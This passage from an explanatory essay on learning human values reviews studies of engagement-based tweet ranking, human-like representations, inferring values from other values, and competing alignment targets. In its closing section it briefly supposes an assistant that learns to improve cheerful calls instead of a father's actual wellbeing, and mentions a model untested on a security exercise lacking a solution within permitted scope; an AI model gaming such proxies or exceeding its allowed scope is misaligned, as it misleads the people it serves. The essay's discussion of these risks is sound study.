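| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

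Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks tweets by predicted engagement. The forecasts therefore served their purpose, but users said they liked the selected tweets only slightly more overall, and liked the political ones less. Engagement is some guide to what people want, but it is misleading about politics, which matters to many of them.

Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person said they wanted them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want therefore gives a different answer from watching them, but it doesn't necessarily reveal what they would endorse after hearing from the other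 side.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and choosing from twenty tweets is much easier than ranking a whole platform. The study also covers a single moment. Over longer periods, a ranking influences whom people follow and so changes the preferences it is supposed to serve.

None of this shows what Twitter's networks represented internally. They may have contained a good representation of which posts people regret reading, since regret probably helps to predict who will reply. That representation would have made no difference to users, because the platform ranked posts by predicted engagement.

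### Learning values from fewer mistakes

A system that already represents the world somewhat as people do may need much less feedback to learn what they value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that it must not steal a wallet either, without first trying it.

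Whether a predictor's model of human values can guide an AI system depends on which actions the model treats as similar. In the simplest version of the method Wynn and colleagues analyze, a robot predicts the score of a new action by multiplying the score of a known action by the similarity between the two. If stealing candy scores −2 and the robot rates stealing a wallet as 0.9 similar, it predicts −1.8 for the wallet. A robot that groups actions by the size of the object might rate the similarity at 0.1 and predict −0.2, which would make stealing the wallet seem nearly harmless.

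Wynn and colleagues measure representational alignment as the correlation between a system's similarity judgments and people's. In their experiments, a learner repeatedly received ten actions from a list of 50, chose one, and got a reward based on how people had scored that action. The learner's similarity judgments stayed fixed, so it could learn only the scores. Systems with more human-like similarity judgments learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on new actions. The same pattern held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

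The result supports Wentworth's idea that a modest signal can be enough when the learner already has the right concepts. It doesn't address the problem of approval, because the feedback came directly from the scores the learner was supposed to learn. One set of preliminary simulations was also partly circular, because the researchers built the "perfectly aligned" similarities from the moral scores. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient.

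### Inferring values from other values

Some values never show up in behavior because the occasion never arises. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, despite knowing nothing about the cousin's history with scorpions. The cousin presumably values staying healthy, and a scorpion threatens that.

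De Font-Reaulx proposes that AI systems should reason in the same way, from values to other values. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where the impact on $x_i$ is the expected value of what happens to $x_i$ if $o$ occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't. The probabilities are the person's own. Suppose that Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks that a vaccination would lower her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she rates the injection itself at −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her.

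An ordinary reward function could record that Miriam gives vaccination a value of 5, but not that she wants it because of the flu. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to zero and the vaccination is worth −1, but a system that had learned only that Miriam likes vaccinations would book her another one.

This helps most with outcomes that serve or threaten something basic, including disasters that have never happened. Barnett's observations about GPT-4 suggest that language models can also answer many questions about such outcomes, although without showing which values the answers depend on. The formula helps less when basic values conflict, because it needs the intrinsic values as inputs, and those face the same non-uniqueness as any other reward function. It also uses the person's own beliefs, so any mistakes in those beliefs affect its results. De Font-Reaulx asks whether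 an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless, and leaves the question open.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Better inference can't settle what an AI should do with a preference once it has found one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests, and values, and argues that the technical and moral sides of alignment are interrelated.

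These targets can easily conflict. At one in the morning, a man tells his television to play the next episode. He has asked for one episode, his past behavior suggests that he would like three, and it is in his interest to sleep. If he were rested and thinking about tomorrow, he might prefer that the television suggest going to bed, or he might resent the suggestion. Even if a predictor could perfectly forecast his reaction to each possibility, somebody would still have to decide which target the television should follow.

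A single ranking of outcomes may also poorly describe what people care about. People's choices often violate the consistency that a utility function requires, for example when the value they place on a gamble depends on the alternative. De Font-Reaulx objects that such a function leaves out people's reasons. For Miriam, that problem has a technical remedy. When a person hasn't settled how to weigh privacy against safety, or when two people disagree about it, there may be no existing preference for a predictor to find.

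### What each kind of predictor offers

A goal-based predictor provides an explicit reward function that its developers can read, correct and give directly to a planner. But the function may be wrong in ways that forecasts don't reveal. For example, a navigation system that planned with a reward function fitted to taxi drivers could copy any misjudgment they make about traffic lights and send everyone down slow local roads.

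A pattern-based predictor trained on human writing is a much richer source of information about human values. It has probably learned something about humiliation, broken promises and scorpions, none of which appears in a list of road features. But to use this knowledge, a developer first has to find it in the model, and Wentworth points out that nobody knows what kind of object a representation of human values would be. The developer can avoid the search by asking the model questions, but then has to rely on its answers.

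The developer then has to test the representation, or the answers, in cases where what a person values differs from the signs that usually accompany it. For the daughter and her father, these cases include weeks when he is miserable but cheerful on the call, or content but tired. If the representation tracks his cheerfulness on the call, an assistant built on it will learn to improve the calls rather than his wellbeing.

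Finally, the developer has to make the system act on the values it represents, even when they conflict with its task. The explicit reward function has an advantage because a planner uses it by construction. With a language model, developers have to train the model to act on those values, then test whether it does so in situations that the training didn't cover. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had not tested it on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the exercise was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.
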